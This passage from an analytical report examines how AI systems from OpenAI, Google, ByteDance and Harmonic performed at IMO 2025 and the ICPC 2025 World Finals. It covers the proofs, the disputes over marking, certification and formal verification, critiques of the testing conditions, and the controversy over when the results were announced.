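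Marcus and Davis thought OpenAI's long coordinate calculation for the geometry problem might reflect a limit in the system's understanding. That is possible, but coordinates are a legitimate way to solve olympiad geometry, and a correct proof that uses them earns the same marks as any other. Epoch AI considered the problem laborious for people too.

The obvious approach works on Problems 4 and 5. In Problem 4, each term of a sequence is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the term before. Google's proof and Chen's both show that every term must be a multiple of 6, so each step either multiplies the term by 13/12 or leaves it unchanged. In Problem 5, Alice and Bazza take turns choosing numbers, Alice under a limit on the sum and Bazza under a limit on the sum of squares. Both proofs use the same strategies: Alice plays zeros and then one large number, and Bazza always plays the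 largest number the rules allow. In Chen's proof, Alice waits until her large number is enough to win by itself. In Google's, she plays it sooner, so the proof needs an extra calculation to show that Bazza could not have prepared for it.

### Problem 6: the tiling question

Problem 6 asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to leave exactly one uncovered square, or hole, in every row and every column of a 2025 by 2025 grid. The tiles can be any size, but their sides must lie on grid lines and they can't overlap.

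The correct answer is 2112 tiles, roughly half as many as are needed with the holes along the diagonal, the natural first guess. In that arrangement, each row needs one strip to the left of its hole and one to the right, except the first and last rows, which need only one. This takes 2 × 2025 − 2 = 4048 tiles, and no other tiling around a diagonal uses fewer.

A 4 by 4 grid shows how moving the holes off the diagonal reduces the number of tiles. With the holes on the diagonal, the grid takes 6 tiles. With the holes in columns 2, 4, 1 and 3 of successive rows, a 2 by 2 tile fits in the middle and four dominoes fit around it in a windmill pattern, for a total of 5. The full grid works the same way with 45 by 45 tiles, since 2025 = 45^2. It takes 44 × 44 = 1936 of these tiles and 176 smaller ones around the edge, for a total of 2112.

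A separate proof must show that no arrangement uses fewer tiles. One way is to mark squares so that no tile can cover two of them, which means there must be at least as many tiles as marks. *Vibe Reasoning* (2025), a case study of this problem, connects the method to "fooling sets" in communication complexity, a branch of computer science.

To choose the marks, read the holes from left to right and find the longest chain that keeps rising and the longest that keeps falling. Let their lengths be r and s. A theorem of Erdős and Szekeres implies that r × s is at least 2025, so r + s is at least 90. Suppose the two chains share a hole. They then divide the grid into top, bottom, left and right regions. Mark the square directly above each hole in the top region, the square directly to the left of each hole in the left region, and likewise for the bottom and right regions. A hole on only one chain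 belongs to two regions and gets two marks, and the shared hole gets four.

No tile can cover two marked squares, because it would also have to cover a hole. There are 2025 + r + s + 1 marks, but four fall outside the grid, such as the one above the hole in the top row. Since r + s is at least 90, Matilda needs at least 2025 + 90 + 1 − 4 = 2112 tiles. If the chains cross without sharing a hole, the proof needs a small extra argument.

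*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) prints a later model's failed answer, which reaches 4048 through the false claim that the columns can be rearranged to put the holes on the diagonal without changing the number of tiles. This fails in the 4 by 4 grid, where moving the holes to the diagonal sends the two middle columns to opposite ends and splits the central tile in two.

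OpenAI's system returned no answer to Problem 6, and Google's document stops after Problem 5, so neither has a published attempt at it. Wei told Sequoia Capital that models are better at problems made up of many small steps than at combinatorics problems that need a leap of insight. The published proofs fit this description. In Problem 3, each substitution gives some information and suggests the next one. In Problem 6, nothing about the diagonal arrangement suggests a windmill, and finding the windmill does not prove that it is the best arrangement.

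According to Marcus, 45 contestants got 1 point on Problem 6 and another ten got between 2 and 5. Mark schemes written since the contest differ on what earns partial credit. The graders in *QED-Nano* (2026), which describes a small proof-writing model, note that one scheme gives a point for restating the holes as a permutation (an ordering of the numbers from 1 to 2025), while the scheme of the testing project MathArena gives none. They agreed with MathArena that the step was too trivial to earn a point. The benchmark *ComBench* (2026) gives partial credit for a valid construction, or for the permutation together with the inequality about rising and falling chains.

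Epoch AI inferred that no language model had even found the number 2112, because MathArena's scheme awards a point for a construction that achieves it and no model received partial credit. The inference is sound for the public models that MathArena tested. It is weaker for Google's contest system, because the coordinators used a different scheme, but vEnhance also understood at the time that the construction was beyond existing models.

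### Terse and polished proofs

The companies' proofs are written in very different styles, which is easy to see in the third step of Problem 3, where the mathematics is the same. OpenAI's version ends with "impossible. So cannot. So indeed:" followed by the conclusion. Google DeepMind's has "This is impossible as q | n implies q | q^n", where the vertical bar means "divides". Marcus and Davis compared OpenAI's style to an unpractised mathematician talking through a proof and muttering reassurances, and thought Google's could go into a journal article with little editing.

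In Asher's thread *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (2025) on a forum for users of Lean, Alex Meiburg reported that some readers found the terse style efficient and unambiguous, while others would take points off a student who wrote that way. Meiburg preferred it to the way other language models often cover an invalid step with a phrase like "by a standard result".

Wei's explanation, that a small team hadn't optimised for readability, doesn't account for why the unoptimised style looks like this. Commenters in the *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* thread suggested that heavy reinforcement learning produces it, since the proofs resemble the private reasoning of other models trained this way. One thought that short drafts are useful to a system that drafts and redrafts, and that OpenAI may have skipped a final clean-up. A commenter on *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* cited a precedent in DeepSeek-R1-Zero,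 which was trained by reinforcement learning without also being trained to imitate readable examples, and whose developers had complained about its poor readability.

These explanations are plausible and compatible with each other, but the style may matter little. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the team considered having ChatGPT rewrite the proofs more readably, then decided to post the originals for transparency. The polish of Google's proofs might come from such a rewrite, in which case it would be little evidence of how the system reasons.

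Style alone shouldn't affect the score. Marcus and Davis, despite their criticism, did not think OpenAI's proofs should lose points for it. IMO markers are used to rough scripts, and vEnhance often had more trouble with handwriting than with foreign languages. But terse writing can leave out something that matters. On Problem 3, markers had to distinguish between a claim about some prime, about all sufficiently large primes and about all odd primes. The printed part of OpenAI's proof is clear on this point, because its conclusion is explicitly stated "for all n". Google's proofs were better received. Luong and Lockhart quote the IMO president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that graders found them clear, precise and mostly easy to follow.

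### How much five easier problems can show

An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, five of the six had difficulty ratings of 25 or below, and the other was rated 50. According to Epoch AI, only one other IMO since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems in that time were rated 50.

Epoch AI argued that the exam therefore revealed little about new abilities. Google had already announced in May that Deep Think had solved a USA Mathematical Olympiad problem rated 30, and a public model could sometimes solve Problem 3. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024. Solving problems rated up to 25 did not exceed any of these earlier results, and failing to solve one rated 50 ruled out only extremely rapid progress. A system that could solve nothing rated above 25 and a system that could solve most problems rated 40 would both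 have scored 35.

The proofs largely support this argument. Problems 3, 4 and 5 can be solved with the approach a well-trained student would try first, and Problem 2 can be solved with persistence. vEnhance also wanted to see how models would do on problems harder than the first five but easier than the sixth.

The argument is weaker where it depends on the ratings. MOHS measures how hard a problem is for people, and Problem 1, the lowest-rated, was the one that held Seed Prover back. Going by the ratings, it would count for almost nothing as evidence, but it may have been one of the more demanding problems for language models in July 2025. Epoch AI itself thought it might be the most interesting of the six, and guessed that the systems needed more thinking time to find a way around the geometry.

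Epoch AI also conceded that the result was some evidence of reliability. Each system submitted one proof per problem, and all five proofs were complete and had no logical gaps. A model that sometimes solves a medium problem is much less useful than one that almost always does, particularly if the user can't tell which attempts are wrong.

This reliability seems to be the most important thing the proofs show, although five problems are a small sample. A system could make this kind of progress through many attempts and a good verifier, without any new mathematical ability.

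### What a finished proof leaves out

A proof's correctness doesn't depend on whether it took one attempt or ten thousand. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes a related analogy from the mathematician Terence Tao. Suppose a team leader gave the students several days per problem, let them work together, steered them away from dead ends or submitted only the best of six solutions. The students would still have written everything on the page, but a team that might struggle to reach bronze under normal rules could reliably reach gold. If nobody found a good solution, the leader could also withdraw the team quietly, leaving no script to read.

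Readers can't distinguish between most of these situations from the published proofs. Google said its system combined several lines of reasoning, but its proofs read like the work of a single writer. OpenAI's proofs look more like working notes, with half-sentences and phrases like "So indeed", but they too are submitted answers. OpenAI has not published the hours of reasoning that led to them.

The text of a proof also can't show where an idea came from. Google's reduction in Problem 1 was neat enough that one forum reader wondered whether an equivalent problem had appeared in the model's training data. Settling that would require searching the data, which Google has not released.

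## The disputes over marking, certification and the timing of the announcements

The arguments over the IMO results began within hours of OpenAI's post on 19 July 2025. People often conflated four questions: whether the proofs were correct, whether anyone had marked them as coordinators mark students' scripts, whether anyone had checked the conditions under which the systems worked, and whether the companies behaved properly in announcing when they did. Whether OpenAI was considerate towards the students, for example, has no bearing on whether its proof of Problem 3 is correct.

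Correctness is the easiest issue to settle because anyone can read the proofs, and most of the argument was about other issues. The IMO confirmed that Google's five answers were complete and correct. Epoch AI read both companies' answers and found no logical gaps in OpenAI's either.

### Who marked the answers

OpenAI arranged its own marking. In the announcement reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Wei wrote that three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently, and that OpenAI finalised the scores once all three agreed. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, reported that the marking was blind but did not say what OpenAI hid from the markers. If OpenAI hid that a machine had written the proofs, the clipped style would soon have revealed it. Wei also did not say whether the three gave the same scores from the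 start or discussed them until they agreed. IMO coordinators routinely settle scores by discussion, but three matching scores reached separately would be stronger evidence.

Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that nobody had marked OpenAI's proofs by the IMO's official guidelines, so its claim to gold could not be verified, according to Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Model Wins Gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*. Luong led Google's own entry and was hardly neutral, but his objection is reasonable because the official mark scheme is confidential and OpenAI's markers didn't have it.

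OpenAI's system scored nothing on Problem 6, so losing a single point on its other five proofs would have meant silver. If official coordinators had independently taken one point off each proof with probability 0.05, the expected loss would be only a quarter of a point, but the chance of keeping all 35 points would be 0.95^5, or 0.77. A small doubt about the marking therefore creates a fairly large doubt about the medal, but hardly changes what we should think about the system's ability.

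The marking scheme matters only if a proof has a gap or a step that the marker can't follow. Outsiders could easily mark such a proof wrongly, since even coordinators struggle to predict what they will need from the scheme. According to vEnhance, the Problem 3 team argued at length before the exam about a deduction that probably never came up, and failed to plan for several mistakes that did. Problem 3 was the cleanest to mark in 2025, and most of the other teams "had a really rough time".

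The terse writing in OpenAI's proofs was the most likely source of trouble. One participant in Jiang's thread *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025), on a forum for Lean users, couldn't understand the proofs and thought the score would depend on how charitable the grader was. Others found them clear. Coordinators would probably have given OpenAI 35 points, but none of them did. Joseph Myers, one of the 91 coordinators on the Sunshine Coast, didn't think any of them had taken part in assessing OpenAI's scripts.

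Google's claim was stronger. Luong and Lockhart wrote that IMO coordinators had "officially graded and certified" its results, using the same criteria as for students. Some coordinators disliked this kind of language. In a blog post, *IMO 2025* (2025), a volunteer grader wrote that employees of an AI company walked up to graders with laptops at the closing dinner and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot. The grader called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because asking a couple of individual coordinators is very different from marking through channels that the people in charge of coordination have endorsed.

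The grader didn't name the company with the laptops, so the story isn't evidence against Google in particular. Google also had a statement from the IMO's president confirming its score, which a quick consultation over dinner would not provide. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, also provided evidence. It reported an IMO-certified mark of 2 out of 7 for its system's incomplete work on Problem 1, and thanked the IMO for helping to organise the scoring. A marker needs a mark scheme, or something very like one, to give 2 points for an unfinished proof.

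Nobody has published how many coordinators read Google's answers, when they read them, or whether the problem captains were involved. Coordinators also go over a student's script in a meeting with a team leader, which an AI system does not have. The IMO clearly stood behind Google's score, but it is much less clear whether it reached that score by its usual procedure. For five complete proofs, the usual procedure would probably have led to the same score.

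### What the IMO certified

Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, made two statements that seem at first to conflict. The first was in the IMO's closing-day statement of 19 July, which a participant copied into Jiang's thread. For the first time, the IMO had invited selected AI companies to a "fringe event", where they presented their work to students and privately tested their models on the year's problems. Dolinar welcomed the progress but said that the IMO "cannot validate the methods". It could not confirm how much computation the companies had used, whether people had been involved, or whether anyone could reproduce the results. It could say only that a correct proof is valid, whether a student or an AI model produces it.

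Dolinar's caution in this statement was apparently about the companies that had cooperated with the IMO, which included Google. The statement circulated just after OpenAI's announcement, but the timing doesn't fit a rebuke to OpenAI, because it mentions an event due "later this morning" and OpenAI posted in the early evening, Australian time.

Two days later, Google quoted Dolinar in its post as confirming that Google DeepMind had "reached the much-desired milestone" of 35 points, which he called a gold medal score. Google added at the foot of the page that the IMO had confirmed that the answers were complete and correct, but that its review did "not extend to validating our system, processes, or underlying model".

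These statements are consistent, because Dolinar vouched for five answers and the points they deserved but declined to vouch for how anyone had produced them. Google's post, however, presents the certified score alongside claims that nobody at the IMO had checked, such as that the system finished within 4.5 hours. Those claims matter because the headline says the system "officially" achieved the gold-medal standard, and a student who handed in the same five proofs after a week would not get a gold medal. Only the score was official, and the comparison with gold medallists still depended on Google's account of the conditions.

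Certification gave Google a real advantage over OpenAI only on marking. Axios's statement that only Google had officially entered the competition is misleading. ByteDance and Harmonic, an AI start-up that specialises in mathematics, also tested systems in cooperation with the IMO. There was also no AI competition to enter, as the organisers had stressed at the time, according to Myers in Meiburg's thread *Harmonic* (2025).

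### Formal proofs and what they left to trust

ByteDance and Harmonic avoided most of the argument about marking by having their systems write proofs in Lean. A computer can check these proofs, so their acceptance doesn't depend on who the markers are or whether they like the style.

ByteDance's research group, ByteDance Seed (2025), announced on 23 July that its system, Seed Prover, had scored 30 points, a silver-medal level. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the system then worked on them for three days. Its geometry program solved Problem 2 in two seconds. Problem 5 took less than a day, while Problems 3 and 4 each took the full three days and produced Lean proofs of 2,000 and 4,000 lines. On Problem 1, the system found the right construction within the three days but needed four more to finish the proof, which was also 4,000 lines long. It therefore had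 five complete proofs a week after starting. By December, a successor could prove the same five problems in 16.5 hours, according to ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025).

Harmonic followed on 28 July with proofs of Problems 1 to 5. *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes a system that combines a program that searches for Lean proofs, an informal reasoning system that proposes lemmas and translates them into Lean, and a geometry solver. Harmonic stressed in *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) that the proofs "did not require human checking". The Lean users in Meiburg's thread did check them, and had several complaints.

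One dispute was over where Harmonic's answers came from. Problems 1, 3, 4 and 5 all ask the contestant to find an answer, and a Lean theorem has to state that answer before anyone can prove it. Myers noticed that the file given to Harmonic's prover already contained the answer, which he called "easy mode". Tudor Achim, Harmonic's chief executive, replied that a separate system had proposed each answer and passed on nothing else, but he wouldn't explain how that system worked. If Achim's account is right, machines produced both the answers and the proofs. But a Lean check can't confirm this, since it would accept the same proof if a person had typed in the answer.

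The proofs of Problems 3 and 4 also used a command called native_decide. Normally Lean builds a proof that a small, heavily tested core program can check step by step. With native_decide, it runs compiled code and accepts the result, so anyone who relies on the proof has to trust the compiler as well. Niels Voss thought that when someone has an incentive to cheat, readers should treat this command like a gap in the proof. Kim Morrison went through each use by hand and judged them correct, although two of them depended on default values that Lean fills in after an error. ("True, but ... not reassuring.")

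Myers concluded that a proof counts as an informal solution if a person has to review it in this way. By that strict standard, Harmonic was wrong to say its proofs needed no human checking, at least for two of the five problems, though there is no sign that the proofs themselves are wrong. Achim said Harmonic rarely found errors caused by the command and could switch it off with little loss of performance.

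ByteDance's solution to Problem 2 raises a similar issue. The company published it as an ordinary document and the other four solutions as Lean files. Myers regards a geometry proof as informal if it is written in a special-purpose language and takes some of its information from a diagram, as AlphaGeometry's did in 2024. ByteDance's proof may well be of this kind.

ByteDance and Harmonic each translated the problems into Lean themselves, so their systems were not attempting exactly the same tasks. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had pointed out before the contest that a team could try several translations in private until it found one that suited its system. He had also emailed the organisers to suggest an official Lean version but received no reply. Achim said there was no official version because there was no official AI competition. Myers believed the IMO would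 have supplied one if asked. The chief coordinator discussed the idea with him at the start of the event, but a few days later it turned out that the companies wanted the problems only in English.

### Were the systems taking the same exam?

Terence Tao, who won an IMO gold medal as a student, made the best-known criticism of the comparison with human contestants. He listed ways a team leader could change the exam while the students still wrote every word of the solutions. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces the list in full. Several of the changes match how the developers described their own 2025 systems.

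| Tao's changed condition | OpenAI | Google | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students get days for each problem, or a machine that speeds up time | 4.5-hour sessions, with many lines of reasoning in parallel | 4.5-hour limit, with many lines of reasoning in parallel | Three days |
| The leader rewrites the problems | No | No | Yes, into formal language |
| Students use software or the internet | No | No | Lean and a geometry program |
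| Students share partial progress | "Multi-agent" system, details withheld | System combined several solutions | System built up a shared pool of lemmas |
| The leader suggests approaches | No IMO-specific context | General hints, written beforehand | None reported |
| The leader submits the best of several scripts | System chose, method withheld | System combined its solutions, method withheld | Lean rejected failed proofs |

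Simple arithmetic supports Tao's suggestion that such changes could turn a doubtful bronze into a reliable gold. If six students each have an even chance of solving each of Problems 1 to 5 and no chance of solving Problem 6, they average 17.5 points each, a little below the 19 needed for bronze in 2025. The chance that at least one of the six solves a given problem from the first five is 1 − 0.5^6 = 0.984. If the leader can submit the best script for each problem, the team gets 35 points with probability 0.984^5, or about 0.92.

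Real students' results are not independent, so the true gain would be smaller. It would also depend heavily on the problem. Only six contestants fully solved Problem 6, so choosing the best script would have given at most six countries a full solution.

Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, made the same complaint about best-of-n in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, and added that human scores would probably rise too if students could pool their scripts. In Jiang's thread more than two weeks before the exam, however, Myers had accepted that a system might make many attempts, provided that it chose which to submit and kept the submission to a length a human might write. He ruled out having a person pick the best of a system's 100 attempts.

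According to the developers, the systems themselves chose what to submit, so they would pass Myers's test and fail Riehl's. But Dolinar said the IMO couldn't check whether this was true. During OpenAI's run, Wei was reading his model's partial progress and checking its proofs by hand. Nothing suggests that he influenced what it submitted, but no outside observer was there to confirm that he didn't.

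Tao concluded that people should be wary of simple comparisons between AI systems, or between AI systems and students, unless they are based on a controlled test that the competing teams hadn't chosen themselves. He wouldn't comment on self-reported results whose methodology the developer hadn't disclosed before the contest. He later added that he wasn't referring to any particular result.

Many readers assumed Tao meant OpenAI's, and some thought he was unfair. A commenter in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* argued that most of his list didn't apply unless OpenAI was lying, because the company hadn't rewritten the problems, supplied tools, intervened during the run or picked answers by hand. Brown also said that the model had used no tools and had not looked anything up. These are good answers to about half of Tao's list, but they don't address his time machine scenario, in which students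 experience months of time during a four-and-a-half-hour exam. Running many lines of reasoning at once is fairly close to that, and OpenAI has never disclosed how much computation it used.

In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Zvi Mowshowitz conceded Tao's points but denied that they mattered much. He argued that almost any high-school student would still score zero with nearly all of these advantages. He also thought it fair to let AI systems run in parallel in a test if they can do so in the real world, although he saw a place for a category with limited computation.

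Mowshowitz and Tao are mostly answering different questions. The number of copies running doesn't matter if we only want to know whether a machine can produce five olympiad proofs in a day. Wei made the stronger claim that OpenAI had evaluated its model "under the same rules as human contestants". The rules about time and tools were the same, but rules written for one person with a pen don't limit the things that matter most for a computer system. The comparison between Google and OpenAI has the same problem, because both scored 35 but one may have used a hundred times as much computation as the other.

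The announcements also left the time limit unclear, which an agreed protocol would have prevented. A participant in Jiang's thread *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025) concluded from them that OpenAI had used both 4.5-hour sessions and Google only one. The difference may be real, or it may only reflect Google's use of the singular in "the 4.5-hour competition time limit".

### No rules in advance

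Buzzard had worried about this before there were any results. On 28 June, in Jiang's thread, he criticised teams for working behind closed doors and marking their own solutions, and people for choosing the best of 100 attempts. He was also nervous because nobody knew which companies would take part or which would keep quiet if they did badly, and he expected "possible chaos" in July. Myers wrote on the same day that any developer who wanted a fair assessment should already have been asking the IMO to have its coordinators mark the AI scripts after the students' scripts for the same problems.

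The worry that developers could stay silent about poor results is justified. The IMO publishes every contestant's mark on every problem, but its closing-day statement referred to "a selection of AI companies" without naming them. The public learned of four systems. All four had proved the first five problems by the time their developers announced results, although ByteDance's finished one proof only after its three-day attempt. Outsiders cannot tell how many other systems attempted the problems. OpenAI had made no arrangement with the IMO, so it could have withheld a low score, such as 14 points.

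The four announced results are still real, but this means they can't show how often a heavy-compute system of mid-2025 would have solved five problems, and they are a poor guide to which company was ahead.

Myers went further after Harmonic's announcement, asking whether the company, if it ever solved an open problem, would also publish a list of the problems its system had tried and failed to solve. Andy Jiang thought this was an odd demand, like asking a mathematician after a lecture about all the questions they couldn't answer. Myers replied that a company whose stated goal is mathematical superintelligence has to let mathematicians compare its success rate with their own, and that leaving out failures is publication bias. Myers has the stronger argument, because mathematicians don't usually sell their services on the strength of their best result and, as another participant observed,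 a customer would like to know if a solution took 100 attempts. Developers have less room to select their results at the IMO than in research, because the six problems are fixed and all four developers had to admit that their systems had failed on Problem 6.

### The sequence of announcements

The dispute about timing is easier to follow with the dates in order. Times are local to the Sunshine Coast.

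| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| About May | The IMO emails OpenAI about a Lean version of the contest, and OpenAI declines, according to Brown |
| 15 and 16 July | Students sit the two papers |
| 16 July | IMO representatives meet the cooperating companies, which agree to announce on 28 July or later, according to Mikhail Samin |
| 19 July, morning | Closing-day statement, with Dolinar's caution about methods |
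| 19 July, about 5:50 p.m. | Wei announces OpenAI's score on X |
| 19 July, later | Closing party |
| 20 July | Harmonic writes on X that the IMO Board asked it to wait until 28 July |
| 21 July | Google announces its score |
| 23 July | ByteDance announces its score |
| 28 July | Harmonic announces its result |

People gave three different accounts of when OpenAI posted. Brown said, in a post that Willison quoted, that it was at about 6 p.m. Australian time, "after the award ceremony concluded". Myers complained that it was before the closing party. Samin, a critic of OpenAI on X, wrote that it was before the closing ceremony. (Jackson wrongly describes Samin as OpenAI's former chief technology officer.)

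The evidence indicates that Brown and Myers were both right. The ID number of each X post encodes the time of posting, and the number in the link to Wei's announcement gives 5:50 p.m. on the Sunshine Coast. *IMO 2025*, written by a volunteer grader who had no wish to defend OpenAI, puts an AI company's post within an hour of the students receiving their medals. So the medals came first and the party came afterwards. Whether the last speech had finished by 5:50 is harder to establish, but Samin's version must be wrong if it means that OpenAI announced before the students had their medals.

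The mistake seems to have spread through hearsay. Edwards attributed the claim about the ceremony to an IMO coordinator who had spoken to Samin. But Samin, in his own post, copied in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, attributed it to "a friend". He cited the coordinator for a different claim, that the Jury and coordinators considered the announcement rude, in words almost identical to those Myers had used on the Lean forum. Myers wrote there about the closing party, and somebody may have confused the party with the ceremony.

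### What OpenAI had been asked to do

Brown said that before the announcement he spoke to a member of the IMO's board, who asked OpenAI to wait until after the award ceremony, and that OpenAI did so. "At no point did anyone request that we announce later than that," he wrote. He also said that the IMO had never approached OpenAI about a version of the contest in natural language. In another post, which Edwards quoted, Brown wrote "We weren't in touch with IMO" apart from a conversation with one organiser. That statement seems to conflict with the email about Lean two months earlier, though he may have meant only that OpenAI had made no arrangements for the contest.

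Myers reported a conversation at the closing party with Ria van Huffel, the IMO's secretary general. He said he couldn't speak for the IMO or its board and hadn't discussed the matter with Dolinar. But van Huffel was happy for him to report that the general sense of the Jury and coordinators was that it was "rude and inappropriate" for AI developers to make announcements so close to the IMO. The coordinators generally thought companies should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony.

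Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said on 21 July that the company hadn't announced its results the previous Friday because the IMO Board had originally asked all AI laboratories to wait until independent experts had verified the results and "the students had rightly received the acclamation they deserved". He said the IMO had now given Google permission to announce. Willison had earlier repeated a rumour that Google was waiting for its own publicity department, but withdrew it after reading Hassabis's explanation.

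Hassabis mentioned no date, but Harmonic wrote in its post of 20 July that the IMO Board had asked it and the other participating companies to hold their results until 28 July. This matches Samin's account of the meeting on 16 July, so there was almost certainly a request to wait until 28 July.

The request is much less likely to have reached OpenAI. Edwards wrote that OpenAI appeared to have violated an "embargo agreement", but OpenAI had not agreed to anything. Myers didn't think OpenAI was among the companies that cooperated, and Samin's source, who was critical of the company, accepted that it might not have known about ground rules agreed at a meeting it didn't attend. Samin also claimed that the organisers had directly asked OpenAI not to announce immediately after the olympiad, which Brown denied. The board member who spoke to Brown could settle the question but has given no public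 account, so Brown's is the only account of that conversation.

OpenAI therefore probably kept to the only request it had received, but that is a weak defence against the charge of discourtesy. An organisation that cared about the IMO's wishes could easily have found out what the other companies were doing. Mowshowitz similarly concluded that OpenAI broke no agreement but still failed to honour the competition properly. He was more forgiving because a small team had put the effort together at the last minute.

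The coordinators had two reasons to want a delay. The first was to keep attention on the students, who in the volunteer grader's opinion deserved it to themselves for much longer than an hour. The grader blamed OpenAI's post for the rush of rival announcements and for press coverage that focused on AI. Myers had given a more practical reason in June. Straight after the IMO, many of the people best able to assess an AI result would be on long flights home from Australia and unable to answer journalists' questions. A week's delay would have let them read the proofs first.

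Edwards reported that OpenAI's post prompted Google to bring its announcement forward by a week. ByteDance announced two days after Google and said it had confirmed its score with the IMO beforehand. Only Harmonic waited until the agreed date of 28 July, and Myers thanked it for doing so.

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, learned from the episode almost at once. It began in Bolivia at the end of July, and AI companies were taking part there too. When the IOI's committee first discussed their participation, it had no signed agreement with them. According to the minutes published by the IOI (2025), Benjamin Burton, a committee member from Australia, warned of the "immense backlash" at the IMO over the lack of transparency and advance notice. The committee then accepted written rules. Companies had to wait a week from the start of the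 closing ceremony before announcing their results, all release them at the same time, and have the IOI approve their announcements. A company whose system competed on site, supervised by IOI staff, could say that the staff had verified there was no meaningful human involvement. A company that took part online had to say that nobody had verified this.

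## The programming contest, where a machine judged the answers

The ICPC World Finals on 4 September 2025 avoided most of the July dispute about marking, because nobody had to decide whether a proof was clear enough or how many points to deduct for a gap. A computer ran each submitted program on test data that the judges had prepared, then accepted or rejected it. It accepted Google's programs for 10 of the 12 problems and OpenAI's for all 12.

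### What hidden tests settle

An ICPC contestant sees the problem statement and a few sample inputs with their answers. The judges hide the rest of their test data, which includes large inputs and awkward special cases. The problem page of the ICPC (2025) sets a time limit for each test run and a memory limit of 2 GB. A program that only reproduces the sample answers will fail the hidden tests, and one that tries every possibility will usually run out of time.

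Hidden tests don't check reasoning, however. An IMO contestant who guesses the right answer without a proof gets at most 1 point, but an ICPC contestant who guesses the right method gets full credit. On Problem B, about a game played on a blackboard, at least one solver worked out small cases by computer, noticed a pattern involving prime numbers and submitted a program that used it without proving it. An accepted program is therefore strong evidence that its method works, but weak evidence that its author knows why. A faulty program can also pass if no test exposes the fault.

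Automatic judging also makes repeated attempts much more valuable. A system that is right one time in five, and can't identify its own correct answers, gains nothing from extra attempts if it may submit only once. If it can submit nine independent answers to a judge that reliably identifies a correct one, its chance of success rises from 0.2 to 1 − 0.8^9, or about 0.87. The ICPC lets contestants keep submitting, with a time penalty.

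In a thread that jonathanirvings started on Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers, users discussed whether a system could exploit this. One commenter suggested that a program could extract the hidden tests bit by bit through its verdicts. Another replied that the ICPC doesn't tell contestants which test a program failed. A program that compiles can be rejected for a crash, a timeout or a wrong answer, so eight rejections can come in at most 3^8 = 6,561 sequences, or about 13 bits of information. A single input for Problem C can describe 20,000 ducts, so a cheat could learn very little of the test data this way.

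Neither system made many submissions. OpenAI made 20 for the 12 problems it solved, and a commenter in the thread gave Google's total as 17 for its 10. On the ICPC scoreboard, the champions from St. Petersburg made 21 submissions to solve 11 problems. The University of Tokyo was more accurate than either company, solving 10 problems with 11 submissions.

### Google's ten problems

Google's system competed live over the internet, under ICPC rules and with guidance from the organisers, according to Lin and Cheng. It started 10 minutes after the students and solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more by the three-hour mark. Its total time was 677 minutes, compared with 1,116 for Tokyo, the highest-ranked human team that solved ten problems. Google would therefore have come second, behind St. Petersburg, which solved 11.

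The late start doesn't affect this. If Google measured its times from its own start, counting from the students' start instead would add 10 minutes to each of the ten problems, for a total of 777 minutes.

Google's system was much faster than the human teams. At minute 45, no team had solved more than four problems, and the 139 teams together had solved only five different ones. St. Petersburg, the first team to solve eight, took 150 minutes. Some of the system's advantage probably came from working on many problems at once, which three people sharing one keyboard can do only to a limited extent.

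Lin and Cheng don't name the two problems Google missed, but they write that the best AI and human solutions together would have covered all 12, so at least one team must have solved each problem Google missed. The two were most likely G, which two teams solved, and B, which eight solved, since every other problem except C had at least 20 solvers. If B was one of them, the miss is a little surprising, because a system that can run code should be good at computing small cases and looking for a pattern.

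Google explained more clearly than it had in July how its system combined parallel attempts. For the ICPC, several Gemini agents each proposed a program, ran code and tests in a terminal, and then revised their programs based on all the agents' attempts. Google had also used reinforcement learning to train the model on very hard programming problems, with feedback on its results.

Sharing attempts distinguishes this from best-of-n. Suppose one agent writes a program that is correct but far too slow, and another writes a fast program with a bug. Both fail if submitted separately. But an agent that can see both can run them on thousands of small random inputs, find one where the answers differ and use it to locate the bug. Competitive programmers call this stress testing. A commenter on Codeforces asked whether the agents did it. Lin and Cheng don't say that they did, but their description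 is consistent with it.

Running code gave the system a much better verifier than a model that reads a proof and looks for mistakes, because a program that crashes on a small input is certainly wrong, however confidently the system presents it.

### OpenAI's twelve

OpenAI used GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model to generate solutions, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI said that the first submission was correct on 11 problems and that the hardest problem took nine submissions. GPT-5 solved those 11 problems, and the experimental model solved the last one. Ahmed El-Kishky, OpenAI's research lead for the contest, later confirmed that the models could compile and test programs in a sandbox but had no internet access.

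Crouse (2025), in *How OpenAI Trained to Beat the World's Best Coders*, reports from an interview with El-Kishky that the experimental model solved the last problem on its second attempt. This fits with nine submissions if the first seven came from GPT-5 and the last two from the experimental model, but neither account confirms this or names the problem. A commenter on Codeforces understood OpenAI to be claiming that GPT-5 had solved C, in which case the last problem was most likely G.

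The eight rejected submissions added 8 × 20 = 160 penalty minutes, but time only breaks ties between entrants that solved the same number of problems, so the penalty could not have moved OpenAI out of first place. Even if the judge had accepted all 12 programs in the final minute, for a total of 12 × 300 + 160 = 3,760 minutes, OpenAI would still have ranked above St. Petersburg, which solved 11 problems in 1,478 minutes.

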